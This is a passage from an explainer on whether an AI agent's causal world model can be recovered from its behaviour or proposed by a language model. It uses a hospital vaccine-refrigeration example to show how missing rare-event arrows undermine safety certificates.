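The theorem covers every part of the state, so if the state includes the vaccines' temperature, the estimates describe how actions affect it. But the limit on the error is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if P is 0.5. If the action trips a breaker once in 10,000 times, the error can be as large as 0.0015, which is 15 times the true probability. A model in which the breaker never trips is therefore consistent with the theorem. To rule out that model, the agent would have to handle sequences of more than about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn transitions with low probability.

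Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state, that the probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails if vaccines spoil and no one can replace them. Richens and colleagues prove that behaviour gives no useful limit on the error for agents that are optimal only at goals about the immediate next step.

In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that sometimes fell far short of the required success rate, which suggests that it can work outside the theorem's assumptions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sub-goal sequences the agents had learned to handle.

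Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues looked inside a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had learned an internal representation of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions unlike those in training. This is evidence that a network can use a model of its subject in unfamiliar states. However, Othello's rules are the same in every position, whereas a breaker changes what matters above 10 kilowatts.

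Carey doubts that designers can rely on models of this kind. Real AI systems do not adapt well to every possible change, so they do not always have a causal model of their surroundings. Whatever they have learned may also be spread over millions of internal numbers that are hard to read. An engineer who does extract a graph should still investigate if it contains a path from the blower to the vaccines. A missing path does not show that the vaccines are unaffected, because the agent may never have needed to learn that path.

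### Asking a language model for the arrows

An engineer could also give a language model a list of variables and ask it which ones affect which. Richens and Everitt note that large models score well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about how they do it and whether it counts as causal reasoning. A high score may also measure the wrong ability. A question that names two related variables and asks which is the cause tests whether the model can identify an arrow's direction, not whether it would have proposed that arrow.

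Overall accuracy can hide missing arrows too. Suppose a hospital graph has 20 variables and 30 true arrows out of 380 possible ones, counting directions separately. A language model that proposed no arrows would be correct on 350 of the 380, or 92 percent. The useful figure for a certificate is the share of true arrows the model leaves out. Even when that share is low, the chance of missing at least one arrow grows with the length of the path, as it did with the lines that PC deletes.

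A language model may have learned that refrigerators need electricity and that warm air leaks through open doors, but it cannot determine which appliances share a circuit in this hospital unless someone provides that information. Repeating the question may only produce the same omission.

The engineer can still safely use the model's suggestions to add arrows to her graph. As with other doubtful arrows, she can add each one and remove it only when she has a physical reason. For example, if the model suggests that the air conditioning might affect the vaccines through the power supply, she can add that arrow and then check the wiring. She should keep her own doubtful arrows even if the model doesn't suggest them.
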